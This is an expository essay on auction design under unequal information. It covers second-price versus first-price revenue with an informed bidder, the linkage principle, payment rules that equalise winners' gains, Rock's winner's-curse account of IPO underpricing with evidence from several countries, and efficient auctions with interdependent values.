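Suppose a good is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 to everyone, and only one of the two bidders knows which. The informed bidder can do no better than bid the true worth. Suppose the uninformed bidder bids x, from 0 to 1. If the good is worth 1, he is outbid (or, at x = 1, ties and gains nothing). If it is worth 0, he wins and pays the informed bidder's bid, which is 0. He breaks even whatever x is, so every x gives an equilibrium.

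The seller collects x half the time, so her average revenue can be anything from 0 to 1/2, the good's average value. The informed bidder keeps the rest of that value. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, the equilibrium described in the last section gives the seller and the informed bidder 1/4 each.

There are also stranger equilibria. In one, the uninformed bidder bids 10 and the informed bidder always bids 0. The uninformed bidder therefore gets the good for free every time, and the informed bidder can't gain by outbidding him, because winning would cost 10.

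### Spotting bad goods and spotting good ones

Abraham, Athey and colleagues (2011) ask in *Peaches, Lemons, and Cookies* which of these outcomes to expect in online advertising. At the time, Google's ad exchange ran a second-price auction each time someone opened a web page, and the winner showed that person an advertisement. Some advertisers could recognise the visitor from a cookie, a small file that a website leaves on a user's computer. A cookie might show that the visitor often shops online, or that the visitor is a computer program, which makes the view worthless to every advertiser.

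To choose among the equilibria, Abraham and colleagues imagine that a stranger occasionally joins the auction and bids at random. In the example, if the stranger's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an uninformed bidder who bids x sometimes wins a worthless good and pays the stranger's bid. The bidder never wins a valuable good, because the informed bidder bids 1 for those, and so loses x²/4 on average each time the stranger appears. The only bid that avoids this expected loss is 0, however rarely the stranger appears. Abraham and colleagues keep the equilibrium that remains as the stranger's chance of appearing approaches zero.

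With one informed bidder and any number of uninformed ones, their method always selects a single equilibrium. The informed bidder bids his estimate, and the uninformed bidders bid the lowest estimate he could have. The seller's revenue equals that lowest estimate, even if that estimate is very unlikely.

The kind of information the informed bidder has therefore matters a great deal. The table below shows the seller's average revenue, calculated from the formulas of Abraham and colleagues, when an ad view is again equally likely to be worth 0 or 1.

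| What the informed bidder can recognise | First-price | Second-price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One in ten of the good views | 0.475 | 0.474 |
| One in ten of the worthless views | 0.475 | 0 |
| Every view | 0.250 | 0 |

If the informed bidder can recognise some good views, his lowest estimate of a view's value is 0.474, when he sees nothing special, so the others can safely bid that much. If he can instead recognise some worthless views, he bids 0.526 when he sees no warning, and any lower bid from the others wins only the views he has rejected. The others therefore bid 0, and he gets almost every view free. His average gain is 0.5, the full average value of a view, although he has useful information about only one view in twenty. The same information is worth 0.025 to him in a first-price auction.

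The first-price auction still raises revenue because, as with the oil tract, the informed bidder would bid next to nothing if the others stayed out, and that would draw them back in. In the second-price auction he can bid 0.526, keep everyone else out, and pay nothing. Abraham and colleagues prove that with one informed bidder the first-price auction always earns more than their second-price equilibrium. If values lie between 0 and 1 and average E, the first-price auction earns at least E². That minimum is 0.25 here, which is what the seller gets when the informed bidder recognises every view.

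For a pure common value, the seller could avoid the problem by offering the good to one bidder at its average worth. This works less well if the informed advertiser can also make better use of the view, for instance by tailoring the advertisement. Suppose any of five advertisers may turn out to hold the cookie, and a good view is worth 1.4 to the holder. The view is then worth 0.7 on average if the holder always gets it, but an advertiser who buys in advance would pay only 0.54. Abraham and colleagues suggest an entry fee followed by a second-price auction. Each advertiser expects to gain 0.14 from the auction, so the seller can charge just under that and collect nearly 0.7 in fees, even though the auction brings in nothing. Advertisers must pay before they know who holds the cookie, because one who knew he would never hold it would refuse.

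### A different way to choose the equilibrium

In *Information Asymmetries in Common-Value Auctions with Discrete Signals*, Syrgkanis, Kempe and Tardos (2015) study two unequally informed bidders under a mixed rule, in which the winner pays their own bid with some probability and the losing bid otherwise. They find that this rule has only one equilibrium and that revenue falls as the probability of paying one's own bid rises. The seller therefore does best as that probability approaches zero and the rule becomes nearly a second-price auction. The journal version contrasts this result with the collapse in second-price revenue that Abraham and colleagues predict. Sérgio Parreiras had found earlier, in *Affiliated Common Value Auctions with Differential Information*, that with two bidders any such mixture of prices earns at least as much as the first-price auction.

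The good worth 0 or 1 shows how much the two methods differ. Under the mixed rule, the seller gets 1/4 on average, no matter how large or small the chance that the winner pays their own bid. As that chance shrinks, the informed bidder bids close to 1 when the good is worth 1, while the uninformed bidder bids close to 1 half the time and 0 the other half. His high bids are a kind of free-riding, because he relies on the informed bidder to set a fair price. Syrgkanis and colleagues also find this free-riding in general.

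The methods disagree because they disturb the auction in different ways. If the informed bidder might have to pay his own bid, he would lower it whenever he expected no competition. The uninformed bidder could then win good items cheaply, which keeps him in the auction. If a stranger occasionally bids instead, the informed bidder always bids the item's full worth, so the uninformed bidder gains nothing by bidding high. The stranger seems the better model of an ad exchange, where anyone might turn up, and the mixed payment rule may suit two companies that know each other well. Small differences in taste could also disturb the auction, and Abraham and colleagues note that the equilibrium can then depend on how large these differences are for each bidder.

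A seller may prefer a rule that doesn't depend on this choice. Zhang (2024), in *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond*, looks for the lowest average revenue that a common-value auction can produce, whatever the bidders know. He allows for bidding algorithms that learn by trial and error, and requires only that no single fixed bid would have earned an algorithm more in hindsight. This guaranteed revenue is positive for the first-price auction and grows with the number of bidders, but it is zero for the second-price auction because one of the lopsided equilibria might occur. This is a good reason to make winners pay their own bids if one bidder may know more than the rest.

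### When public information lowers the price

The advice is different if the bidders are alike. Milgrom and Weber assume that all bidders have the same kind of evidence and that their signals are affiliated, which roughly means that a good signal for one bidder makes good signals for the others more likely. The second-price auction then earns at least as much on average as the first-price auction. An ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, earns at least as much as either, because bidders learn from when the others drop out. The seller can also raise the average price by always publishing expert appraisals.

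This last result is an example of the linkage principle. A bidder with a good signal profits because his rivals don't know how good the item is. An appraisal that tends to be high when his signal is high makes the rivals bid more in those cases, which reduces his profit. This is also why, in the last section, the informed bidder had to raise his bid after everyone learned that the tract was worth at least half the maximum.

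*The value of information in a sealed-bid auction* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) shows that when only one bidder is informed, the seller can lower the price by publishing information that complements that bidder's. Suppose a tract has oil, worth 1, only if the rock in the neighbour's well matches the rock in a government sample, and the two are equally likely to match or differ. While the government keeps its sample secret, nobody knows anything useful, and everyone bids 1/2. Once it publishes the sample, the neighbour knows exactly what the tract is worth, and the other companies still know nothing useful. In a first-price auction, the government's average revenue falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

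Syrgkanis and colleagues show that the principle can fail even when signals are affiliated, the auction is first-price and each bidder has only two possible signals. Suppose two bidders each privately toss a fair coin, and the good is worth 1 if both coins land heads and 0 otherwise. Each bids 0 after tails. After heads, each bids a random amount up to 1/2, high enough on average that neither makes a profit, so the seller collects the good's full average worth of 1/4. Now suppose the seller makes the first bidder's coin public. If it shows tails, the good is worthless and the seller gets nothing. If it shows heads, only the second bidder knows the good's exact worth, because the second coin is still private, and the seller gets 1/4 on average. Her average revenue over both cases falls to 1/8, and the second bidder gains the other 1/8.

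Unequal information can do similar damage without any announcement. With two fair coins, the seller gets the good's full expected value under either rule. If the second coin instead lands heads 80 per cent of the time, it is less informative than the first, and the good is worth 0.4 on average. The seller then gets 0.25 in a first-price auction but only 0.1 in the second-price equilibrium that Abraham and colleagues select. The bidder with the fair coin keeps the rest.

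*A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (2026) adds that the principle can fail when bidders choose how much to learn.

### Payments that leave all winners equally well off

The payment rule determines how much of the gain goes to the seller and, when there are several identical items, how the winners share the rest. Finster and colleagues study this split because a company can invest what it gains from an auction, and one that gains too little may not survive to compete again. In their model, each bidder wants one item, and values can fall anywhere on the scale from purely private (c = 0) to purely common (c = 1).

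Finster and colleagues compare payment rules on the same set of signals. One rule is more equitable than another if the difference between any two winners' gains is never larger under it and is sometimes smaller. Some pairs of rules can't be ranked this way, because each does better for some signals. For those pairs, they compare the average variance of the winners' gains.

Among rules that mix the highest losing bid with the winner's own bid, the most equitable mixture depends on c. With a purely common value, bidders who pay their own bids pay different prices for the same thing, and the most optimistic winner does worst. With private values, a single price favours the winner with the highest value, as with the two pollution permits, and paying one's own bid usually narrows the gap between winners. Finster and colleagues show that, for many common distributions of signals, the weight on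 the winner's own bid should be at least 1 − c, because any smaller weight is less equitable. There are exceptions for unusual distributions, such as when almost everyone values an item at about 1 and a few people value it at about 0. A single price can then be more equal than paying one's own bid, even with private values.

No mixture makes the gains exactly equal unless the value is purely common. Under the efficient rule that Finster and colleagues construct to equalise them, a winner with signal s pays

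p = (1 − c) × (s − y − G(y)/g(y)) + V(y),

where y is the highest losing signal, G(y) is the probability that a given bidder's strongest excluded rival has a signal below y, and g is the corresponding density. V(y) is the item's expected worth to a bidder who has signal y and is exactly tied for the last item.

In their simplest example, three bidders compete for two items, and signals are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The formula becomes

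p = (1 − c) × (s − y(2 − y)/(2(1 − y))) + c × (1 + 5y)/6.

The table gives each winner's payment and gain for two possible values of the losing signal, when values are private (c = 0) and the winners' signals are 0.9 and 0.6. Each entry lists the 0.9 winner first.

| Rule | Payments, loser at 0.5 | Gains | Payments, loser at 0.1 | Gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single price | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.50 |
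| Own bid | 0.33, 0.26 | 0.57, 0.34 | 0.33, 0.26 | 0.57, 0.34 |
| Equalising | 0.15, −0.15 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.79, 0.49 | 0.11, 0.11 |

Under the equalising rule, the winners gain the same amount as each other, but that amount varies a lot, and the seller sometimes pays a winner to take an item. She still earns 0.5 on average over all possible signals, as under the other two rules.

A winner can't gain by lying about her signal if the others are truthful, even though her payment rises with the signal she reports. Understating it saves her a little whenever she still wins, but it also loses her the item when the losing signal is just below her own, which is when the payment is lowest. Under the formula, these two effects cancel.

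As the common part of the value grows, the rule has smaller differences between winners to correct. Two winners' payments always differ by (1 − c) times the difference between their signals. For the winners above, the gap is 0.30 at c = 0, 0.15 at c = ½ and zero at c = 1, where both pay (1 + 5y)/6, as in a single-price auction. With a purely common value, both winners can lose money, and they lose the same amount. If the signals are 0.55, 0.52 and 0.50, for example, each winner pays 0.58 for something worth 0.52. The rule protects every winner from a loss only when values are private.

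### What about the losers?

Even if all winners gained equally, people with low signals would gain less on average because they win less often. In the private-value example, a bidder with a signal of 0.2 gets an item 36 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for a bidder with a signal of 0.9. Their average gains, counting the times they lose, are 0.04 and 0.57. Finster and colleagues note that any rule that gives the items to the people with the highest signals, and gives no one a reason to lie, must give people with higher signals a higher expected gain.

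One response is to change who wins. Finster and colleagues show that a lottery that gives everyone the same chance can also equalise the winners' gains. In the example, the seller can do this by charging each winner 0.5 minus the other winner's signal. Nobody can then affect their own payment by lying, and the seller breaks even on average. The seller can also announce that she will use the efficient rule with some probability and the lottery otherwise, and collect the bidders' reports before drawing which rule applies. Varying that probability gives a range of rules between efficiency and equal chances, all with equal gains for the winners. If each rule is equally likely, the bidder with a signal of 0.2 gets an item 51 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent under the efficient rule. The items' average total worth to the winners falls from 1.25 to 1.125, and the seller's average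 revenue falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

The other response is to leave the winners as they are and pay the losers. Finster and colleagues give the example of a fishing cooperative, which might want to give its quota to the members who can use it most profitably and still have all members benefit equally. They prove that payments can equalise everyone's gains under any rule in which a higher signal never lowers a bidder's chance of winning. With signals of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, all three bidders gain 0.56, which the loser receives in cash. The seller still averages 0.5. But everyone also shares the bad outcomes. If the signals are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, each bidder is 0.37 worse off, including the loser, who pays and gets nothing. Bidders who know only their own signals would agree to this, but some would regret it once they learned the others'.

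In these examples, nobody is better informed than anyone else, because all the signals come from the same distribution. The result for all bidders also allows different distributions, so it can cover a bidder whose signal barely varies and therefore reveals little about the good. But the formula then gives every bidder the average gain that the most advantaged bidder needs to tell the truth, and the seller pays for this. If the good is a public oil tract, the public would have to give each uninformed company as much as the neighbour's information is worth to the neighbour, and the uninformed companies would win no more tracts than before.

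## Rationing at a fixed price when some applicants know the quality

A seller who doesn't want to run an auction can post a price and draw lots if too many people apply. People who know little can do badly under this method, even though every application has the same chance. When the oil company sent front companies to a posted-price sale, a genuine applicant could expect to get mostly bad tracts. The same thing happens without front companies whenever enough applicants can recognise good offers and apply only for those.

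In 1986, Kevin Rock used this idea to explain a puzzle about initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public. The company sets a price with the help of an investment bank, the underwriter. The shares usually trade above that price on their first day, so the sellers could apparently have charged more. *IPO Underpricing* (Ljungqvist, 2004) puts the average first-day rise in the United States since the 1960s at about 19 per cent.

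### Equal odds, unequal results

Suppose a company offers 100 units at a price of 100 each. The units are equally likely to be worth 120 or 80 each. Uninformed applicants can't tell which, so they always ask for 100 units in total. Informed applicants ask for another 100 only when the units are worth 120.

In a good issue, there are 200 applications for 100 units, so each has a one in two chance of gaining 20, for an expected gain of 10. In a bad issue, only the uninformed apply, and they get every unit they ask for and lose 20 on each. On average, the uninformed lose 5 per unit applied for.

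All applicants in a given lottery have the same chance of winning. The uninformed lose on average because their chance is higher in lotteries for bad units than in lotteries for good ones, so two-thirds of the units they receive are bad. If the informed applied every time, the chance of winning would always be one in two and the uninformed would break even.

A unit that an uninformed applicant receives is worth 120 × 1/3 + 80 × 2/3, or about 93.3, on average. The company therefore has to cut its price to 93.3 to keep the uninformed applying. The units then rise by an average of 7.1 per cent when trading begins, but the uninformed only break even on average. The informed gain an average of 667 per issue, all of it paid by the company's existing owners, who receive 9,333 for units worth 10,000.

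Adding informed applicants makes this worse. At a fixed price, they can't bid away each other's profit as they would in an auction, so they only crowd out everyone else. If informed demand were 300 units instead of 100, uninformed applicants would get a quarter of the units they requested in good issues, and the break-even price would fall to 88.

Rock assumes that informed investors can't buy a whole issue by themselves, so companies need uninformed investors too. Ljungqvist points out that the model works without this assumption if research is costly. If everyone applying were informed, no one would buy bad issues, and someone who applied for everything without research would receive only good shares. Some people would therefore choose to stay uninformed.

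The discount also depends on how uncertain the company's worth is. If the units were worth 140 or 60, the break-even price would be 86.7, so doubling the spread doubles the discount. Beatty and Ritter (1986), in *Investment Banking, Reputation, and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings*, show that the discount rises with uncertainty. They also explain why companies accept it, even though each would prefer to charge more and let the others' discounts keep uninformed investors in the market. An underwriter sells many issues, and it will lose investors if its discounts are too small and client companies if they are too large.

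### What applicants earned

An applicant's return can be much lower than the first-day rise in the share price. SpaceX's shares rose 19 per cent on their first day in June 2026, but one investor who asked for 555 shares got 10 (McGee, Sriram and Saini, 2026, *Retail investors build big dreams on small slices of SpaceX*). That investor's first-day gain was about 0.3 per cent of the sum they had offered to invest.

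Testing Rock's model requires doing this calculation for an uninformed investor who applies for every issue. That isn't possible in the United States, where underwriters decide who gets shares, but other countries have had fixed allocation rules and published the results. In *A Direct Test of Rock's Model of the Pricing of Unseasoned Issues* (1989), Koh and Walter used records from Singapore and found that the apparent profits disappeared once they allowed for rationing. Levis then studied Britain and Keloharju studied Finland. Amihud, Hauser and Kirsh used data from Israel in *Allocations, Adverse Selection and Cascades in IPOs* (2001), and Coakley, Instefjord and Shen used data from a pure lottery in *The Winner's Curse and Lottery-Allocated IPOs in China* (2007).

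| Country | Period | Issues | Average initial return | Average return adjusted for the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 1973–1987 | 66 | 27% | 1% |
| Britain | 1985–1989 | 123 | 8.6% | about 5% or less |
| Finland | 1984–1989 | 80 | 8.7% | positive for small orders, down to −5% for large ones |
| Israel | 1989–1993 | 284 | 12.0% | −1.2% |
| China | 1996–2001 | 562 | 129% | 0.8% |

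The Israeli test is probably the cleanest, because in nearly every issue all applicants received the same fraction of their orders. On average, they received 61 per cent of their orders in issues that then lost value and 23 per cent in issues that gained. The medians were 92 and 1.3 per cent.

The last column of the table combines two effects. Rationing lowers the return on the money an investor offers even if it has nothing to do with quality, and it lowers the return further if the odds are worse in the better issues. Only the second effect supports Rock. Israeli applicants received 36 per cent of their orders on average, which alone would have cut the 12 per cent return to 4.3 per cent. The further fall to −1.2 per cent came from the worse odds in the better issues. In China, where the average chance of success was 1.4 per cent, rationing alone would have cut the return from 129 to 1.8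 per cent, and the bias against better issues accounts for only the last percentage point of the fall.

Coakley and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that the winner's curse can explain China's low issue prices. Only 5 of their 562 issues did worse than the market on the first day, so uninformed investors had almost no losses to be compensated for. The 0.8 per cent is also a return over four days, after interest. An investor who could reuse the same money in fifty lotteries a year would have earned about 39 per cent on top of interest, well above breaking even. In 74 other Chinese issues, which gave every applicant a proportional share, Coakley and colleagues found no significant link between the odds and the return.

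The link also doesn't prove that a few investors know more than the rest. Amihud and colleagues note that it could arise if all investors were about equally well informed and the underwriter sometimes misjudged the price. Most people would then apply when the price was too low and stay away when it was too high. Someone who applied for everything would still lose, but she would know less than nearly everyone else.

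In Israel, applicants needed very little information to avoid the loss. About a fifth of the issues attracted fewer orders than there were units, and investors who applied for those lost an average of 6.6 per cent. They roughly broke even on the rest. An applicant who asked her broker on the day whether orders were coming in could therefore have done as well as Rock's model predicts without knowing anything about the company.

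Other tests give mixed results. *A direct test of the rock's model*, which studies share issues in Hong Kong, found one result that contradicts the model: uninformed investors received larger allocations in issues that rose more. Hanley and Wilhelm (1995) found that American institutions, usually assumed to be well informed, bought about as much of the overpriced issues as of the underpriced ones. A later study that Ljungqvist describes found that institutions earned more than small investors, mainly because they received more of the shares that were most likely to rise. Underwriters choose who gets shares in America, so both findings may reflect their favours more than investors' demand for particular shares.

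Michaely and Shaw avoided the need for allocation records by studying 39 American partnerships that sold shares from 1984 to 1988. Institutions mostly avoided these shares for tax reasons, so uninformed investors faced less competition from better-informed buyers. The partnerships' shares returned an average of −0.04 per cent on the first day, compared with 8.5 per cent for other issues at the time.

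### Other reasons for a low price

Underwriters might keep prices low to avoid lawsuits from disappointed investors. They might also buy shares after the sale to hold up the price, which would hide losses and make the average return look higher. Neither explanation works for Israel, where prices still rose by 12 per cent even though nobody had sued an underwriter and the law didn't allow this kind of support.

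Owners may also want many small shareholders, either because this makes the shares easier to trade or because managers would rather not have a large shareholder watching them. Amihud and colleagues found that issues with larger initial returns attracted more orders, though Rock's model also predicts this.

They also found that Israeli underwriters didn't raise prices enough after the stock market had gone up, even though everyone could see that it had. Rock's model doesn't explain this pattern, which accounted for about 5 of the 12 percentage points. Loughran and Ritter have suggested that owners who are already getting more than they expected don't mind selling for somewhat less than they could get.

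In China, government price caps may be the main reason new shares rise so much on their first day of trading. For most of the past three decades, regulators capped issue prices relative to company earnings, partly because they feared unrest if small investors lost money. In *Initial Public Offerings Chinese Style*, Qian, Ritter and Shao (2024) found an average first-day return of 222 per cent in periods with a cap and 60 per cent in periods without one. The gap was still 45 percentage points after they allowed for differences between companies and years.

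Ljungqvist concludes that unequal information has a large effect on issue prices, though some of the theories he has in mind concern what the underwriter or the company knows. He doubts that the discount only pays for investors' research. American companies gave up $62 billion through the discount in 1999 and 2000, far more than the research is likely to have cost.

### Reserving units for small applicants

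The seller can set aside some units for small applicants. If the company in the example reserves 50 units for the uninformed, they receive half of what they ask for in both good and bad issues, and they break even at a price of 100. The informed compete for the other 50 units, which go unsold in a bad issue. The company's average loss falls from 667 to 500, counting the unsold units at their true worth.

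This protection disappears if the company passes the unsold units on to the small applicants. They then receive 100 units in a bad issue and 50 in a good one, as in the original lottery. To protect them, the company or its underwriter has to keep the unsold units.

India divides its share issues into several pools. In the Kusumgar issue of July 2026, investors asked for 28 times the shares available in the retail pool and 300 times those in the institutional pool, according to Moneycontrol's *Kusumgar IPO का अलॉटमेंट आज, 13 जुलाई को* (2026). Small applicants would have done much worse in a single pool, but their odds within the retail pool still vary with demand. Moneycontrol's *QIB इस मजबूरी में लगा रहे पैसे?* (2026) counted 15 issues, out of more than 100 that year, in which small investors applied for fewer shares than their pool held. A small investor who applied to every issue got all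 the shares they asked for in those 15.

The pools also separate people by how much they invest, which is a poor guide to what they know. India's limit for a retail application is ₹200,000, though the regulator may revise it, according to Free Press Journal's *SEBI May Consider Revisiting ₹2 Lakh Investment Limit For Retail Investors*. A well-informed person with modest savings is therefore in the same pool as uninformed applicants. Having many pools also benefits people who understand the rules. Yadav's *Jio Platforms IPO, Retail, Shareholder Or Employee Quota* compares the limits, discounts and allotment rules of each pool to help applicants choose.

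Reserving shares can cost the company more than the revenue lost on unsold shares. Underwriters sometimes reward investors who reveal what they know by giving them most of the underpriced shares. Ljungqvist explains that if a rule sends half the shares elsewhere, the underwriter may have to cut the price of every share by $2 to give the same reward that a $1 cut gave before. SpaceX planned to reserve up to 30 per cent of its shares for individuals, who ended up with about 20 per cent, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX investors at US retail brokers got at least one IPO share* (2026).

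### Lowering the price or disclosing more

A lower price is a wasteful way to protect the uninformed, because the informed get the discount too. In the example, cutting the price from 100 to 93.3 costs the company 667 per issue. Of this, 500 offsets the uninformed applicants' losses, and the other 167 is extra profit for the informed.

Discounts on China's scale do much more harm. Qian and colleagues calculate that a company raising 1 billion yuan with an average first-day return gives away 1.7 billion, which can be nearly 16 per cent of the company's value after the sale. Many fast-growing companies have listed abroad instead, and others have not raised money from the public. The discount then moves money from owners to investors and also leaves some good projects without funding.

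The company can also reduce the information gap. If it published the true worth of its units and then priced them at 120 or 80, it would get 100 on average, so it should be willing to spend up to 667 on disclosure. It has to set the price after disclosing, since nobody would pay 100 for units they knew were worth 80. *Voluntary Disclosure and Informed Trading* cites evidence that detailed disclosures in share issues reduce the information gap and make prices more accurate.

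Companies can also hire a respected underwriter or auditor to vouch for them. Habib and Ljungqvist found that in American share issues from the early 1990s, an extra dollar spent on reducing the discount would have saved the owners 98 cents, so companies were already spending about the right amount.

### Letting the auction set the price for small buyers

Government bond auctions avoid the bias in a different way. The US Treasury lets small buyers submit a non-competitive bid, which states an amount, up to a limit, but no price. The Treasury fills these orders in full at the price set by the competitive bids. Professional dealers may have a better idea of what the bond will sell for the next day, but small buyers pay a price that reflects what the dealers know.

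Suppose the company in the example sold its units this way. The small buyers ask for 50 units and always get them, and the informed buyers bid for the other 50. Because the informed buyers want 100 units, competition pushes the price to 120 in a good issue and 80 in a bad one. The small buyers break even, the informed buyers gain nothing, and the company receives 10,000 on average, which is the full average worth of the units.

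This depends on informed bidders competing with each other. An informed bidder with no rivals could offer next to nothing, and the small buyers would pay the same low price, at the seller's expense. The number of non-competitive bids also has to be limited, because competition for the remaining units sets the price.

China sells shares by a similar method. Institutions usually bid in an auction that sets the price, and small investors then enter a lottery to buy shares at that price. The lottery has nearly always allocated at least half the shares. The method requires informed bidders, and Qian and colleagues found that mutual funds' bids were more informative than other investors'. From 2009 to 2012, the longest period without a price cap, the average first-day return was 36 per cent. From 2014 to 2018, when a cap was back in place, it was 315 per cent. Institutions still bid for most issues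 in that period, but the cap usually kept their bids from setting the price.

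## Rules that reward participants for revealing what they know

Small buyers of government bonds pay a fair price because competition among better-informed dealers makes the price reflect what the dealers know. When only one participant knows something, the seller needs another way to learn it. She can set payments that make honest reports worthwhile, then give the good to whoever values it most in light of all the reports. How well these payments work depends on whose value the information affects. Planners who can't charge money, such as those who run waiting lists, need other methods.

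### When nobody knows their own value

With private values, a second-price auction is enough to give the good to the person who values it most, as William Vickrey showed in 1961. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Competition alone can't always ensure that the good goes to that person, because there may be few serious bidders. Maskin notes that US auctions of radio licences often had only two or three per licence.

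If a good's worth to each bidder depends on what the others know, bidders can't simply bid their own value. Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, give an example with three bidders, whose signals are s₁, s₂ and s₃. The good is worth s₁ + s₂/2 + s₃/4 to the first, s₂ + s₁/4 + s₃/2 to the second and s₃ to the third. When the first two both have signals of 1, the good is worth more to the first than to the second if the third's signal is 0.8 (1.70 versus 1.65), but more to the second than to the first if it is 1.2 (1.85 versus 1.80).

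Suppose one of three bidders should never get the good, but his signal determines which of the other two should. In a sealed-bid auction, those two can base their bids only on their own signals, so if those signals stay the same, the same bidder wins whatever the third bidder's signal is. An ascending auction often solves this, because the other two can see when the third bidder drops out. But Dasgupta and Maskin knew of no general way to extend the ascending auction to several different goods.

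### A price the winner cannot influence

Suppose that Ana and Ben each have a signal about the condition of the co-op's car, and that the car's dollar value to each of them is their own signal plus half of the other's. Ana's signal is 80 and Ben's is 40, so the car is worth $100 to her and $80 to him. The co-op could ask for both signals, give the car to Ana and charge her Ben's value, but that $80 includes half of her own report. If she reported 50, the co-op would value the car at $70 for her and $65 for Ben, so she would still win but pay only $65.

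The generalised Vickrey payment does not depend on Ana's own report. The co-op finds the lowest signal at which she would still win against Ben's signal of 40. If her signal were x, the car would be worth x + 20 to her and 40 + x/2 to him. These values are equal when x is 40, and both are then $60, so Ana pays $60.

If Ben is honest, Ana gets the car for $60 if she reports a signal above 40 and gets nothing if she reports one below 40. The car is worth her true signal plus 20, which is more than $60 exactly when her true signal is above 40. An honest report therefore wins her the car whenever it is worth more than she would pay. If her signal were 30 and she reported one above 40, she would pay $60 for a car worth $50.

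To do this calculation, the co-op has to know how the signals affect each person's value. Dasgupta and Maskin remove this requirement by letting people make bids that depend on each other's values. Ana can work out that if the car is worth v to Ben, it is worth 60 + v/2 to her, and Ben can work out that if it is worth v to Ana, it is worth 30 + v/2 to him. The only values that fit both bids are 100 for Ana and 80 for Ben, so Ana wins. She again pays 60, because if the car were worth 60 to her, Ben's bid would also be 60. The method partly meets Wilson's demand that a design should not rely on the seller knowing too much. A bidder who doesn't know how the two values are related can submit a single figure and will do about as well as in a second-price auction.

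With only two bidders, an ordinary second-price auction is efficient too. Ana and Ben would each bid one and a half times their signal, so Ana would bid $120 and Ben $60, and Ana would win and pay $60. The new payment rule is needed when there are more bidders. In the three-bidder example, the first bidder wins and pays 1.63 if the third bidder's signal is 0.8, and the second bidder wins and pays 1.75 if it is 1.2.

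The rule protects uninformed participants while still rewarding informed ones. Suppose that only Ana has a signal, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that the car is worth that amount in dollars to her and $25 plus half of it to Ben. The rule amounts to offering Ana the car for $50. If she declines, Ben gets it and pays what it is worth to her. If her signal is 30, for instance, he pays $30 for a car worth $40 to him. Ben never overpays, even though he has no signal. On average, Ana gains $12.50, Ben gains $6.25, and the co-op collects $37.50.

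Honest reporting is an equilibrium, and Ana would not regret it even after learning Ben's signal. But the rule isn't strategy-proof, because honesty may not be Ana's best choice if others lie. If Ben's signal is 40 but he reports 80, Ana could honestly report 90, win, and pay $120 for a car worth $110. Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely (*Journal of Mechanism and Institution Design*, 2019) point out that the rule has many equilibria, most of them inefficient. They ask which remain when participants repeatedly discard any strategy for which another never does worse and sometimes does better. With two bidders, only the efficient equilibrium survives, under the same condition that makes the rule work. With three or more in a symmetric model, this result also requires each bidder's own signal to affect their value more than all the others' signals combined.

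Economists have also extended the rule to several identical items. *An Ex-Post Efficient Auction*, by Motty Perry and Philip Reny, does this through bidding and doesn't require the bidders to be alike. It credits Lawrence Ausubel with a version in which people report their information directly.

### When better news should send the good elsewhere

The condition, called single crossing, is that when two participants are tied for the highest value, a rise in one's signal must raise that person's own value more than it raises the other's. It holds in the example because Ana's signal counts in full towards her own value and by half towards Ben's. It always holds with private values, because one person's signal doesn't affect anyone else's value.

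Now suppose that only participant 1 knows a number s, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The good is worth s to her and 2s − 1 to participant 2. Ideally, she would get it when s is below 1 and he would get it when s is above 1, for an average value of 1.25.

Payments that depend only on her report can't make her report s truthfully if the good is allocated efficiently. Suppose she gets the good after reporting 0.8 but not after reporting 1.2, and the payments make her willing to report truthfully when s is 0.8. When s is 1.2, each report leads to the same payment as before, but the good is worth 0.4 more to her, so she will report 0.8 to get it. Under any rule that leaves her no reason to lie, her chance of getting the good can't fall as s rises, although efficiency requires it to.

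The best feasible rule does not depend on what participant 1 knows. Giving the good to her instead of participant 2 changes the total by 1 − s, which is zero on average, so always choosing her, always choosing him and tossing a coin all give an average total of 1. Giving her the good more often when s is high would lower this average. A fifth of the possible gain is lost, even though participant 1 knows exactly who should get the good.

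Hernando-Veciana and Michelucci (2009), in *Second Best Efficiency and the English Auction*, solve the problem in general. Where efficiency would require a participant's chance of winning to fall as their signal rises, the best rule keeps that chance constant and decides by average values. In one of their examples, only one bidder, an expert dealer, can tell whether a painting is genuine. Suppose a genuine painting is worth $100,000 more than a fake to everyone, and taste adds between $0 and $40,000, with the other bidder's taste adding $20,000. If the dealer's taste adds $40,000, a fake should go to her, since it is worth only $20,000 to the other bidder. If her taste adds nothing, a genuine painting should go to the other bidder, since it is worth $120,000 to him and $100,000 to her. But no rule can give her the fake in the first case and withhold the genuine painting in the second, because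 she values the genuine painting at $100,000 and the fake at only $40,000.

Dasgupta and Maskin describe two oil drillers, one with low start-up costs and high costs per barrel, and the other with the reverse. The first should drill small fields and the second large ones. If only the first has tested a field and he finds that it is large, he will want it more, even though it should go to the second.

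An ordinary ascending auction achieves the best feasible result with two bidders, but it can fail with more than two when only one of them is informed. Once the informed bidder drops out at a low price, the others realise that the good is of poor quality and rush to leave too, so a tie-break may decide who gets it.

Leaving the good unsold in some cases can raise efficiency, even if everyone would value it. Suppose each of two bidders values the good at their own signal plus twice the other's, with signals between 0 and 1. The good should go to the bidder with the lower signal, but the best rule that always sells it ignores the signals and yields an average value of 1.5. Hernando-Veciana and Michelucci withhold the good when the two signals add up to less than a quarter. Bidders with low signals then lose some chances to win when the good is worth little, and the rule can compensate by choosing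 them more often when their rival's signal is high and the choice matters more. By the researchers' formula, the average value rises only to about 1.505.

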